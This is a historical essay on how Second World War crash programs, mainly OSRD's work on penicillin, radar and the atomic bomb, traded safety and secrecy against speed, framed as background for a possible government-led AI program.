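# How State-Directed Crash Programs Handled Safety, Secrecy and Speed

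## What a crash program is and how the wartime ones were run

A crash program is a state-directed effort that puts speed above cost to reach a defined technical goal in an emergency. The best-known ones date from the Second World War, when the US government, often working with Britain, mass-produced penicillin, developed microwave radar, searched for malaria drugs and built the atomic bomb through the Army's Manhattan Project, all in about five years. The planners of Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine effort of 2020, modeled it on the Manhattan Project, and some people now want a similar program for artificial intelligence. If a government did mobilize AI development, whether by directing it, paying for it or taking it over, what would the earlier programs lead one to expect?

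Four aspects of those programs matter here: safety margins, testing, secrecy and diffusion. A safety margin is the capacity, distance, strength or time kept beyond what the best estimate calls for, in case the estimate is wrong. Its size matters because a program in a hurry works from estimates. Tests take time, and managers can shorten or skip them. Secrecy usually meant compartmentalization, which is giving each worker only the information needed for their own task. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from the program that made it into civilian use.

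In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, the economists Gross and Sampat (2021) define a crisis as "an immediate, extreme threat to human life, prosperity, or freedom" and argue that in one, spending too much on research is usually a far smaller mistake than spending too little. Duplicate projects, or a factory built before anyone knows whether the product works, look wasteful in ordinary times but can be sensible in a crisis. Their argument covers money and delay, but not how much danger to workers, patients or neighbors the same hurry can justify.

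### An agency built for speed

Most of the American wartime cases involve one civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). In 1940 the federal government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, expected the country to enter the war badly short of new weapons. He and the heads of MIT, Harvard and Bell Labs proposed a committee of scientists to work on military problems. Bush met President Franklin Roosevelt on June 12, 1940, and the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) was in place fifteen days later, with eight members and no precedent to follow. It chose at the outset to contract research out to universities and firms instead of building its own laboratories.

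The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) was responsible for research, but not for the engineering that turns a prototype into a product, or for medicine. *Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) on June 28, 1941, to cover both. Bush became its director and answered to the president. The NDRC became the OSRD's weapons branch, alongside a new Committee on Medical Research (CMR).

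*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that OSRD spent more than $536 million through over 2,500 contracts. Spending rose from $6.2 million in the first fiscal year to $142.5 million in the third. Bush's staff looked for contractors who needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment, so very little of the money went to building up weak institutions. Ten universities received 61.5 percent of it, with MIT alone receiving 23 percent, and Bush's staff expected critics to object to this concentration. OSRD also paid contractors' overhead, which was new, so that lending out their best people would not ruin them.

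The contracts were deliberately loose. A contractor agreed to study a stated problem and report by a stated date, and the researchers chose their methods. Terms were short, for example six months, with an informal understanding that good work would bring an extension. A committee of scientists could review a proposal within a week. The contractor then usually began work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract.

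The chemist Linus Pauling had such a letter, dated July 25, 1941, for an instrument to measure oxygen in Navy breathing gear. Nearly seven months later, Pauling (1942) wrote to Washington that the work was three-quarters complete and the $4,250 contract had still not come. Larger projects ran the same way. MIT's radar laboratory began research in November 1940, several months ahead of its contract. When Congress was late with the annual appropriations in July 1941, MIT's trustees guaranteed half a million dollars for the salaries of the laboratory's key staff, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. personally guaranteed another half million, according to *Scientists Against Time*, by OSRD's official historian (Baxter, 1968). Starting early in this way did little to compromise safety, because it removed a wait for signatures and kept the scientists' review of each proposal.

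Patent terms were harder to agree on. The NDRC's original clause, later known as the "short form", let the government alone decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it. Several companies refused to sign because they would be lending their best people at cost and might then be shut out of their own line of business. The NDRC negotiated a "long form" that gave the contractor first claim to the patent and the government a free license for military use. OSRD kept the short form for medical work and for the big university laboratories it funded. Atomic research began under the long form, but in the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered officials to control the project through patents as far as possible, and they renegotiated the atomic contracts to the short form, effective from their original dates (Manhattan District, 1946). People whose main concern was getting firms to start work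 therefore set some of the terms on which a technology could reach civilian industry.

CMR, under the pharmacologist A. N. Richards, mostly waited for laboratories to apply, whereas in the NDRC, the weapons branch, scientists and officers thought up projects and then looked for someone to do them. More than thirty committees of outside medical researchers read the applications to CMR and gave each a letter grade, and CMR usually followed their advice. Nobody had tried peer review in medicine on that scale before. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that medical research took less than 5 percent of OSRD's budget and that malaria was the largest division within it. CMR also paid for trials on people, some of them prisoners or patients in institutions.

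Weapons and instruments often went through their last round of testing in combat. Military testers working alone misused devices or drew the wrong conclusions from them, so OSRD began sending scientists to the front with the equipment. The scientists had to stop soldiers from abandoning a device after one bad trial and from relying on it for jobs it could not do.

### What secrecy did inside the government

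Compartmentalization was NDRC policy from the beginning. Employees and contractors had no right to classified information beyond what their jobs required. Baxter calls the agency's security record admirable, but his book also gives an example of the policy's drawbacks. In February 1942 Harvey Bundy, the Army's representative on OSRD's advisory council, warned the Secretary of War that important officers in the War Plans Division did not know about several new inventions, because the services had kept them so secret and development had moved so fast. Bundy's examples included airborne search radar and the proximity fuze, a miniature radio set inside a shell that detonates it near the target.

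The remedy was a joint committee on new weapons, chaired by Bush, which first met that May and reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Baxter judges it a partial solution because it never made contact with the staff planners.

Secrecy rules also applied to inventors who had no OSRD contract. From 1940 the Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret and could withhold the patent. At the height of the war, these orders covered more than half of the patents in the most sensitive fields, and 90 percent in some of them. Gross and Sampat write that the orders kept the technology out of public view but also blocked commercial use and discouraged others from building on the inventions. Firms that did not supply the government moved away from patenting in those fields.

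### The atomic program leaves OSRD

The NDRC inherited a small uranium committee in June 1940, and its leaders disagreed about whether the research had any military value. In October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb might be feasible, but that the evidence came only from laboratory experiments. Roosevelt told him to go ahead. In May 1942 the program had five competing methods of making the explosive material, two for plutonium and three for separating a rare form of uranium, and none had worked at scale. The program's scientific leaders proposed building pilot plants for all five anyway, and Bush and Conant, the president of Harvard, recommended that the Army do the construction.

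The program ran far ahead of the evidence, as even its most successful experiment shows. On December 2, 1942, a team in Chicago produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, but their apparatus would have had to run for 70,000 years to yield enough plutonium for one bomb.

On May 1, 1943, OSRD handed its atomic work to the Army, which took over more than 100 contracts with nearly 50 contractors, worth $19 million. General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, turned the research groups into an engineering and production organization. At OSRD, only Bush, Conant and the physicist Richard Tolman kept their clearance for the subject.

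The handover is one reason Gross and Sampat object to treating the Manhattan Project as *the* wartime model. The project had one product and one customer, and it took over a field in which OSRD had already done the exploratory work. Their "crisis innovation model" instead describes how OSRD worked on dozens of urgent problems at once. Its scientists set priorities with the military users, backed rival approaches when nobody knew the answer, and followed the results through production into the field. Gross and Sampat note that this model has limits, because OSRD's customers were the armed services and their allies, whereas a pandemic or climate change involves countless private users whom no agency commands.

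### Telescoping, with a worked example

Before the war, military planners generally assumed that a new weapon took at least four years from first idea to quantity production. The German leadership shared that assumption and expected a short war, and on Hitler's orders German laboratories stopped basic research on radar from 1940 to 1942. The Americans tried to shorten the four years by running research, testing and factory construction at the same time instead of one after another, a method Baxter called telescoping.

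A hypothetical project has three stages of twelve months each, and every month of work on a stage costs $1 million. Its managers can finish each stage before starting the next, or start a new stage every four months.

| | Research | Testing | Factory construction | Product ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | months 0–12 | months 12–24 | months 24–36 | month 36 |
| Telescoped | months 0–12 | months 4–16 | months 8–20 | month 20 |

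If everything works, both versions cost $36 million and the telescoped one finishes sixteen months sooner. But if the research shows at month 12 that the idea cannot work, the sequential project has lost $12 million, while the telescoped project has lost $24 million because it has also paid for eight months of testing and four months of construction.

Telescoping therefore costs an extra $12 million if the project fails and saves sixteen months if it succeeds. If *p* is the chance of failure and *V* is the value, in millions of dollars, of having the product one month earlier, telescoping is worthwhile when 16 × *V* × (1 − *p*) is greater than 12 × *p*. At even odds, a month has to be worth more than $0.75 million. With an 80 percent chance of failure, it has to be worth more than $3 million, which is still not much for a weapon or a drug that armies are waiting for. This is why wartime managers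 so often overlapped their stages, even when failure was likely.

This arithmetic leaves out the case where the idea works but the design has a fault. If testing reveals a fault at month 14 of the sequential project, no factory exists yet, and the engineers only have to change a drawing. In the telescoped project, builders have already spent six months working from the old design. The managers can tear out part of the plant and lose the time they gained, or run it with the fault. A generous safety margin may absorb the fault, but if there isn't one, all the pressure on the managers is to run the plant anyway.

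Telescoping saves time on whichever method succeeds, while backing several methods at once protects against the failure of any one of them. The atomic program did both. Radar development mostly went step by step, since each set improved on the one before.

### Accidents in OSRD's own projects

OSRD's accident files, now in the National Archives, show how Bush weighed safety against speed when the agency's own people were at risk. *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices* (Kline and Dexter, 2016) reports that OSRD had acknowledged ten deaths by the end of May 1943. Two occurred at the California Institute of Technology during work on the same antisubmarine rocket. A mechanic burned to death in March 1942, and in June an explosive powder killed Carl Sanborn while he was mixing it by a procedure used at least a dozen times before. Bush urged the institute to be vigilant. But he wrote, "If we can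 make speed we will save lives," and told the institute that a search for absolute perfection would be too slow for the war.

This is a serious argument, and ten deaths is a low figure for an agency that engaged tens of thousands of scientists. But the argument covers only the risks that speed makes unavoidable. In May 1944 a flamethrower trailer exploded during a test by Standard Oil, an OSRD contractor, and killed four men. The pressure vessel fell short of industry standards, its welds were poor, and it had leaked and needed repair several times in earlier tests. An OSRD memorandum attributed the explosion to the ordinary hazards of dangerous research at an accelerated pace. The engineering findings point more specifically to the project's lack of a safety margin that other builders of pressure vessels routinely kept.

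### Who wrote the history

Much of what is known about OSRD comes from people who ran it or worked for it. Baxter was its official historian. Irvin Stewart, its executive secretary, wrote the administrative history that is the source of many details about its contracts. Bush wrote forewords to Baxter's book in which he openly argues for his views. In 1946 he presented OSRD's story as proof that free people outperform dictatorships. His 1968 foreword, written during the Vietnam War, uses the story to argue for civilian scientists who work with the military but stay independent of its control.

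Money and power were at stake in these accounts. Toward the end of the war Senator Harley Kilgore wanted the government to steer civilian research and spread the funds widely across the country, while Bush wanted scientists to choose the projects. Roosevelt's famous letter asking Bush to draw lessons from OSRD came out of private discussions between Bush and other presidential advisers, who drafted it to counter Kilgore. For this reason Gross and Sampat advise reading the participants' accounts with caution, though they rely on them too. In *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, the historian Owens (1994) traces the later failure of civilian oversight, which Bush regretted, to the approach that had let him mobilize so quickly.

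Selection is also a problem, because penicillin, radar and the bomb are famous for having worked. Gross and Sampat list it as an open question whether there are failed crisis programs to learn from. Routine paperwork helps somewhat with both problems. Baxter writes that Pauling's oxygen meter was "promptly developed under a contract", but Pauling's own letter shows that the Navy version, at least, was mostly completed without one.

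## Penicillin: factories built early and every lot tested

Penicillin comes from a mold and kills many of the bacteria that cause wound infections, pneumonia and syphilis. Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed the effect in 1928 but could not purify the substance, and it remained little more than a laboratory curiosity for ten years. Then a team at Oxford under Howard Florey took it up, and the biochemist Ernst Chain extracted it from the broth in which the mold grew. On May 25, 1940, the team injected eight mice with a deadly streptococcus and gave four of them penicillin. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the others were alive. Gaynes (2017) reports this result in *The Discovery of Penicillin* but dates the test to 1939. Costello (1966), in *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry*, dates Oxford's first animal tests to May 1940, three months before the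 team published its results.

Doctors knew very little about penicillin when they first gave it to people. According to George Maliha's 2018 history in the *Food and Drug Law Journal*, Florey tested whether people could tolerate it by giving it to a patient dying of breast cancer, whom it could not help. The patient had a severe reaction, as did two Americans treated at about the same time. Florey insisted that impurities from the broth were to blame, and purer batches proved him right. In February 1941, an Oxford policeman with abscesses all over his body improved within a day of his first dose, but the supply ran out before he recovered, and he died a few weeks later. After that, the team mostly treated children, who needed smaller doses, and extracted penicillin from patients' urine to reuse it.

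### From bedpans to tanks

The Oxford mold grew only on the surface of a shallow layer of broth, so making more penicillin meant filling more dishes. Metal destroyed the drug, and the team resorted to enamel bedpans. Workers had to fill each vessel, seed it with mold and harvest it about ten days later. Makers measured penicillin in units of antibacterial activity. One patient needed roughly a million units, and Costello reports that making that much took about 210 liters of broth.

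British drug companies were busy with war work, so in the summer of 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mold to the United States. They visited an Agriculture Department laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which was looking for uses for corn steep liquor, a waste product of cornstarch manufacture. When the laboratory's staff added the liquor to the broth, the mold made far more penicillin. The staff also looked for more productive molds. Only one other strain in a collection of 1,000 produced any penicillin, but a strain from a moldy market cantaloupe yielded six times as much as Fleming's.

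The largest change was to grow the mold throughout the broth instead of on top of it. In this method, called deep-tank fermentation, workers bubble air through a stirred tank of several thousand gallons. Robert Coghill of the Peoria laboratory suggested it at his first meeting with Florey, and Pfizer already made citric acid in much the same way. By 1945 half a liter of broth yielded as much penicillin as 210 liters once had. Time's *Penicillin Production* reported in 1944 that stray bacteria could destroy all the penicillin in a batch within three hours. Because a batch now filled a tank instead of a flask, a single mistake could ruin much more of the drug.

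The government and the drug companies built factories before these improvements were finished. CMR, OSRD's medical branch, brought Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle together in October 1941. Company heads agreed to combine their efforts that December, ten days after Pearl Harbor according to MIT Technology Review. The War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, later recruited about twenty firms and found them equipment. By mid-1944 the industry had put $20 million into plants. Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, counts thirteen companies that built at their own expense, four that the government fully funded and two that combined private and federal money.

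This was telescoping, and some of the companies that built early lost money. Lederle equipped itself for surface culture, could not compete with the deep tanks, and had left the penicillin market by 1947. But the loss fell on an investor, because an outdated plant's penicillin was expensive but could still be tested by the government before anyone used it.

### How much, and at what price

*Certification of Antibiotics* (Welch, 1956) gives American penicillin output in pounds, while HistoryNet gives it in units. Henry Welch ran penicillin testing at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

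| Year | Billions of units | Pounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 29 |
| 1944 | 1,633 | 3,200 |
| 1945 | 7,052 | 14,000 |

Gross and Sampat give monthly output as 425 million units in December 1943 and 117.5 billion in June 1944. The December figure cannot be right. Output rose steeply during 1943, so the year's total could have been at most twelve times the December figure, or 5.1 billion units, which is a quarter of the annual total in the table. Welch's figures also imply a higher total. He values the year's output at about $3 million, which would buy 15 billion units at the Army's highest price of $20 per 100,000 units, and more at any lower price.

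The figure of 425 million units almost certainly belongs to the middle of 1943. Time reported that factories made 100 billion units in May 1944, 250 times as much as a year before, which means they made about 400 million in May 1943. The date matters to anyone who uses penicillin as a model of how fast a crash program can expand production. The 276-fold growth in output took about a year, not the six months implied by Gross and Sampat's dates.

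The price fell almost as sharply. The cost of a million-unit treatment dropped from $200, at $20 per 100,000 units, to $35 by mid-1944 and less than $10 by the end of the war. In late 1955 the Army paid 5 cents for 300,000 units, or about 17 cents for the same treatment, and the glass vial cost more than the drug.

### Ten thousand case reports

While penicillin was scarce, the manufacturers agreed to let CMR organize the clinical testing. They gave CMR the drug for free at first and later sold it at cost. A National Research Council committee under Chester Keefer, a Boston physician, then supplied it to hospitals free of charge in return for a detailed report on every patient. By June 1943 the committee was supplying 22 groups of doctors, according to Time's *20TH Century Seer*. Military doctors ran their own trials that year on wounded soldiers in Utah and New York. Keefer's committee eventually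 collected reports on more than 10,000 patients.

Rationing therefore produced evidence as well as conserving penicillin. Doctors who wanted the drug had to record what it did, and one committee saw all the results. But these were case reports, and doctors did not assign patients at random to penicillin or another treatment, so the committee had no matched group for comparison. A run of recoveries from a bloodstream infection that usually killed was convincing without one. The lack of a comparison group mattered more for milder infections, where many patients would have recovered without penicillin, and for settling the right dose.

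It also left rare side effects undetected. In May 1943 the Army Service Forces described penicillin as "apparently non-toxic" in a monthly report (ASF, 1943). That was true for nearly everyone, but some people are dangerously allergic to it. Later surveys found that such reactions killed between one and two of every 100,000 patients treated, so a series of 10,000 patients would most likely include no deaths. By the 1950s the FDA was recording more serious reactions every year. Even a randomized trial of the same size would probably have missed the deaths, and far more people would have died during the wait for a larger trial than died from the allergy.

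Government researchers also used the need for evidence as a reason to mistreat people. They deliberately infected prisoners in Terre Haute, Indiana, with gonorrhea, and after the war they gave venereal diseases to people in Guatemala.

### Testing every lot

Early penicillin was mostly impurities. Welch reports that the first American product, a dark brown powder, averaged between 100 and 200 units per milligram. Pure crystalline sodium penicillin has 1,667, so only 6 to 12 percent of the powder was penicillin. The rest came from the mold and its broth, varied from batch to batch, and had already made Florey's first patient ill. Factories were also constantly changing their strains, broths and equipment, so a clinical trial of one batch could not guarantee that later batches were safe.

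In September 1943 the armed forces and the War Production Board asked the FDA to test every lot of penicillin. Six technicians began the work with handmade equipment. They checked potency by measuring how far a sample stopped bacteria from growing on a plate. They also tested for acidity, moisture, toxicity, live contamination, and pyrogens, which are impurities that cause fever. To detect pyrogens, they injected a sample into rabbits and took the animals' temperature. The FDA then accepted or rejected the whole lot.

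Lot testing suited a program in a hurry because it did not delay research or construction. Each lot was held only until its own results came back, and the factory could start the next one in the meantime. Managers could also change the process without proving again that it was sound, because the FDA judged the penicillin it produced.

Congress made the system law just before the war ended. The Penicillin Amendment of July 6, 1945 required a certificate for every batch, based on standards that would "adequately insure safety and efficacy of use" (U.S. Congress, 1945). American law did not require proof of efficacy for new drugs in general until 1962. To limit delay, Congress allowed only those tests that would lead to a decision "within the shortest time consistent with the purposes of this section", and it told the administrator to exempt any drug that no longer needed certifying. Exports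 did not need a certificate unless the foreign buyer asked for one.

According to Welch, in roughly ten years from July 1945 the FDA examined 150,000 batches of penicillin and six other antibiotics or antibiotic families, about 7 billion daily doses in all. The FDA rejected or makers withdrew more than 1,000 batches, about one in 150, containing more than 70 million daily doses. Producers paid for the testing through fees that averaged seven-hundredths of a cent per dose, or about $4.9 million altogether, which works out to around 7 cents for each substandard dose kept off the market.

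The benefits of testing are hard to measure, though they appear to outweigh the burden. Nobody knows how many people the rejected doses would have harmed, since a batch could fail for being slightly weak or damp. The rejections also don't include the bad batches that firms avoided making because they knew the FDA would check, which nobody can count. The figures start in July 1945, so they leave out the wartime lots, made when the product was at its crudest and failures were presumably more common.

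Welch was not a neutral witness, either, because he was defending his own program. In 1960 a Senate inquiry also revealed, as Time reported, that he had a personal financial stake in the antibiotics business. Batch certification continued until 1982, even though manufacturing had become reliable, and Congress repealed the law only in 1997. Maliha argues that by then the FDA had found other uses for the program, such as helping generic drugs onto the market.

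### The yellow fever vaccine of 1942

In 1942, the year before the FDA began testing penicillin, about 50,000 US soldiers developed jaundice and dozens died because the Army's yellow fever vaccine was contaminated with hepatitis B. The Rockefeller Foundation, which supplied the vaccine, had stabilized it with human blood serum, and some of the donors carried the virus. Lot testing could not have prevented the outbreak. Researchers who tested veterans' blood in the 1980s estimated that the vaccine had infected about 330,000 people.

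Laboratories could check a vaccine for bacteria and test it on animals, but nobody had identified the hepatitis B virus or knew how to detect it. Hepatitis B also took two to five months to cause symptoms, and by then the Army had injected many more men. Penicillin's worst impurities, by contrast, caused fever within hours, so laboratories could detect them by testing on rabbits.

There had been warnings about the serum. British doctors reported jaundice after yellow fever vaccination in 1937, and vaccine makers in Brazil stopped using human serum in 1940 after an outbreak there. The United States switched to a serum-free vaccine only in the spring of 1942, when the epidemic was already under way. Removing the serum earlier would have given the soldiers some protection against a danger that nobody could yet measure.

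### The synthetic penicillin program

OSRD also tried to make penicillin without the mold, and chemists at the large drug firms hoped to build the molecule from simpler chemicals. Costello reports that Merck expected synthesis to make fermentation plants worthless, just as it had already made it pointless to extract vitamin B from natural sources. Synthesis also appealed to firms because whoever first found a synthetic process would own it. They could not patent penicillin, a natural substance, and the Agriculture Department licensed its deep-tank patents for free to anyone qualified.

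Costello thinks this explains much of the delay between December 1941, when the firms saw the government's patent application for deep-tank fermentation, and June 1944, when civilian hospitals could first buy limited amounts of penicillin. This is a hypothesis, and poor yields and wartime equipment shortages must account for part of the delay. There is firmer evidence that the firms kept their chemistry from one another. In August 1943 Richards, the head of CMR, wrote to Bush that of the seven companies working on synthesis, Merck and Squibb shared their results and Pfizer shared some of its own, but "otherwise, there is no pooling."

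At the end of 1943, Bush and Richards answered with a new kind of contract. Nine firms agreed to pay for their own research and to send their findings to OSRD, which passed them on to the other firms. OSRD would decide who owned the resulting patents and could make the owners license them at a reasonable royalty. Firms had good reason to sign, because the War Production Board could refuse them supplies.

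Synthesizing penicillin was harder than anyone had expected. Chemists could not get enough penicillin to study, and British and American groups did not share enough of what they knew. They settled the structure of the molecule only in 1945, too late to rescue the project, and OSRD closed the program once fermentation had succeeded. Gross and Sampat point out that the knowledge helped later chemists develop the semi-synthetic penicillins of the 1950s. They also note a drawback of running both programs at once, which is that the prospect of synthesis reportedly made firms slower to invest in fermentation tanks. The synthesis program may therefore have delayed production by fermentation.

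### What secrecy protected

The basic science was never secret. Florey's team published how to make and purify penicillin in *The Lancet* in August 1940, and its results with patients in 1941. German scientists learned about penicillin through a German program that systematically copied British and American journals and sent them the copies (Shama, 2009, *Zones of inhibition*). Oxford chemists were still publishing on the molecule in *Nature* in early 1943. The British and American governments later banned such papers, and the full wartime chemistry came out as a book in 1949.

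British officials also tried to control the mold. Fleming had mailed samples to many laboratories in the 1930s. He did not remember sending any to Germany, but he had sent one, which its recipient could not get to grow. When the Germans asked French and Dutch institutes for the strain during the occupation, both handed over molds that made no penicillin. According to Gaynes, a Dutch yeast company in Delft meanwhile worked out its own process from Fleming's 1929 paper and a different mold, which it grew in milk bottles while keeping its German guard drunk. In 1944 an adviser brought the company a Swiss medical journal that described the Allied work, including the use of corn steep liquor.

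German scientists had made some penicillin by October 1944, but Allied bombing crippled their attempts at mass production. Secrecy about the chemistry probably did little to hold them back. They lacked the practical skill of running clean tanks on a large scale, which nobody could have learned from a chemistry paper.

The Soviet Union, then an ally, wanted to learn how to produce penicillin in factories. In January 1944 Florey went to Moscow with a joint British and American medical mission. He exchanged papers and samples with Soviet scientists, who had a penicillin of their own, and showed them how to treat patients. But he was an academic pathologist and could not have taught them to run a factory. Cozzoli (2025) argues in *Liaisons dangereuses* that sending him kept the industrial methods out of the exchange. Officials regarded penicillin as a defensive weapon in biological warfare. Yet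 at about the same time, Britain's War Office had decided to give the Soviets its radar technology, including the production methods.

The restrictions grew tighter after the war. The United States ended its cooperation with the Soviets on penicillin. Britain let the Oxford team share its knowledge of production with them but controlled exports of the Podbielniak extractor, a machine for recovering purer penicillin from the broth. The United States embargoed the extractor in January 1949. The embargo did not hold the Eastern bloc back for long. Czech engineers, who had visited factories in the West, started large-scale production that year, and the CIA reported in 1951 that Czechoslovakia was making the machinery for all the Soviet plants.

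The embargo also hit the new World Health Organization (WHO), which was trying to help poorer and war-damaged countries make their own antibiotics. *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* (Barber, 2024) lists the refusal of export licenses among the causes of WHO's first crisis. By August 1950, eight countries had announced that they were leaving, and Poland named the extractors as a reason. Barber writes as a critic of drug patents, and Cold War politics gave the Eastern bloc other motives to leave, but the embargo did affect supply. India got its first public penicillin factory only after signing an agreement with WHO and UNICEF in 1951. By 1958 the factory was meeting 70 percent of the country's needs.

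### Civilian release and resistance

In the United States, the Army took 85 percent of the penicillin in 1944. Gross and Sampat write that there was enough for civilians by 1943, but Time reported in mid-1944 that production still lagged far behind demand, even after the government had added 1,000 civilian hospitals to the supply list. General civilian sales began in 1945. Because the drug was unpatented, any firm with the ability to make it could do so, and competition drove many producers out of the market. Welch counted twenty producers during the war and only nine in 1956.

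Cheap penicillin led to resistant bacteria, a problem that no test of a single batch could detect. Using the drug favors bacteria that can survive it. Chain and a colleague had reported in 1940 that some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillin, and in his Nobel lecture of December 1945 Fleming warned that doses too small to kill bacteria would make them resistant. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, about 14 percent of the staphylococcus infections tested in 1946 were resistant to penicillin, rising to 38 percent in 1947 and 59 percent in 1948.

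## Radar and the proximity fuze: when to use a secret

Radar is harder to keep secret in use than penicillin. An army can treat its wounded with penicillin without showing the enemy how to make it, but radar sends out radio waves that an enemy can detect, and some of the aircraft that carry it crash in enemy territory. The British and American governments therefore had to decide several times whether to use a device when its first use might reveal it to the enemy.

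Radar finds distant objects by timing echoes. A transmitter sends a short pulse of radio waves, and when the pulse hits an aircraft or a ship, a small part of it bounces back. Radio waves travel about 300 meters in a microsecond (a millionth of a second). If an echo arrives 100 microseconds after the pulse left, the waves have covered 30 kilometers there and back, so the target is 15 kilometers away. The direction of the antenna gives the target's bearing.

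A narrower radar beam gives a more exact bearing. The beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. British engineers got a beam about 8 degrees wide from 10-centimeter waves and an antenna 90 centimeters across, small enough to fit under a bomber. At the 1.5-meter wavelength of earlier airborne sets, the same beam would have needed an antenna almost 14 meters across. Baxter adds that a narrow beam picks up fewer stray echoes from the ground and the sea and is harder for an enemy to jam.

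Until 1940, no vacuum tube could produce strong enough pulses at these short wavelengths, known as microwaves. John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, solved the problem that February with the cavity magnetron, a copper block with holes cut into it. Electrons sweeping past the holes generate strong microwaves, much as air blown across a bottle makes a note. The tube soon produced thousands of watts at a wavelength of about 9 centimeters.

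### The third-best design

Britain already had a radar network by then. Robert Watson-Watt, the physicist who led its development, believed in giving the forces the third-best design, because the second-best would come too late and the best would never come. The Air Ministry decided on five coastal stations in December 1935 and authorized fifteen more in August 1937. From Easter 1939 the stations kept a continuous watch on the North Sea approaches.

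The British stations used waves more than 10 meters long, which radio engineers already knew how to produce. The stations were poor at detecting low-flying aircraft and could not follow a raid inland. German ground radar was more precise, and Baxter thinks no Allied ground set surpassed it until the Army tested an American microwave model in February 1942. But the British stations were working, with trained crews and telephone lines to the fighter controllers, when the German bombers came in the summer of 1940.

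Watson-Watt's rule suits a device whose faults only make it less useful. A radar station that missed a low-flying aircraft left Britain no worse off than having no station there, and engineers could add better sets later. The rule gives less guidance about a design that might injure the people using it.

### Giving the magnetron to a neutral country

In the summer of 1940 Britain had the magnetron but lacked the spare factories to exploit it. Henry Tizard, a chemist who chaired the government's committee on air defense research, wanted to offer it to the United States along with Britain's other military inventions. The United States was neutral and might leak the secrets, and Britain would be giving up something it could have bargained with, so Churchill was reluctant at first. But France had just fallen, and an invention that Britain could not manufacture in quantity might soon be worth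 nothing to it.

Tizard's mission arrived in September without having agreed on what Britain would get in return, and the Americans showed their own work in exchange. On the weekend of September 28, two members of the mission showed a magnetron at the private laboratory of Alfred Loomis, a New York lawyer and microwave researcher who led the NDRC's microwave committee. A group from MIT had spent the summer there trying to build a microwave radar but had stalled because it lacked such a tube. Baxter calls the magnetron "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores." On October 18 the committee voted to recommend setting up a laboratory at MIT.

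Britain benefited from its gift, as American factories were soon building microwave radar for both countries. One of the laboratory's first designs led to a night-fighter radar that later helped settle a British argument about whether to reveal another secret.

### The Radiation Laboratory

The new laboratory opened on November 10, 1940. Gross and Sampat note that its founders named it the "Radiation Laboratory" to mislead outsiders about its work. It began with about 20 scientists, grew from 450 people to more than 1,700 during 1942, and peaked at nearly 4,000.

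On January 4, 1941, the staff got echoes from the Boston skyline with a set on the roof of an MIT building. They could not pick up an aircraft until February 7, when the set followed a small plane out to two and a half miles. The news reached a gloomy committee meeting in Washington by telephone. In March an airborne version detected other planes at five miles. On another flight soon afterward, the radar picked up a surfaced submarine at three miles, and the laboratory adapted the design for hunting U-boats and for use on ships.

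Even at this speed, no American microwave radar was in service by the end of 1941. To shorten the wait for factory production, the laboratory built small batches itself in what it called "crash" programs. The Army asked for the first batch, fifteen night-fighter sets, in February 1941. In 1942 the laboratory's model shop built fifty ground sets that watched for ships and low-flying aircraft, and five of them went ashore in the invasion of North Africa. By July 1945 the laboratory and its shop had supplied $25 million worth of radar, less than 1 percent of the $3 billion worth that the services had received. But the small batches meant that a few units had working sets, and could report problems, while the factories were still preparing.

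The laboratory had expected to give manufacturers a working model to copy, but few firms had the experience to do that, and hundreds of subcontractors made parts. Companies began sending engineers to MIT to learn about a radar set and draw up plans, and the laboratory's researchers followed the set through to the production line. Other researchers went to bases and battlefronts, where they worked out tactics, trained operators and solved maintenance problems.

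### Flying the magnetron over Germany

British bombers flew mostly at night and often could not find their targets. A review of photographs in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had bombed the target had come within five miles of it. Radio beams from Britain helped, but only out to about 350 kilometers. The H2S radar had no such limit. It pointed a magnetron's beam at the ground and drew a rough map on a screen, since towns returned strong echoes and water weak ones.

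Early in the program, on June 7, 1942, the Halifax bomber carrying the H2S prototype caught fire and crashed, killing all eleven people on board. They included Alan Blumlein, the chief designer and an engineer at the electronics company EMI, two of his EMI colleagues, and a scientist from the government's radar laboratory. Investigators traced the fire to an engine nut that a mechanic had not tightened. The fault was unrelated to the radar or its rushed development, but the program had put its chief designer and its prototype on the same flight and lost both. Bernard Lovell, who led the H2S team, thought the project was over. Less than four weeks later, Churchill demanded 200 sets by October 15.

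The team missed that date. On January 1, 1943, only 24 bombers had H2S, all with hand-built sets. Because the right plugs did not exist, many cable ends carried exposed, lethal voltages. The third-best rule could justify a blurred map that made a raid less accurate, but not the risk of electrocuting a mechanic.

Meanwhile the Air Ministry was arguing over whether H2S should fly over Germany. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted the designers to replace the magnetron with a klystron, another kind of microwave tube. A klystron was mostly glass and thin metal, so a small explosive charge would destroy it in a crash. The magnetron's copper block would survive almost anything, and German engineers who found one would understand it immediately and could then build their own microwave radars and receivers to warn of British ones.

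The capture of a magnetron could do the most harm to the campaign against U-boats. In 1942 U-boats began carrying receivers that detected the 1.5-meter radar of British patrol aircraft, which gave them time to dive. These receivers could not yet detect microwaves, but German engineers might learn from a captured magnetron how to build ones that could.

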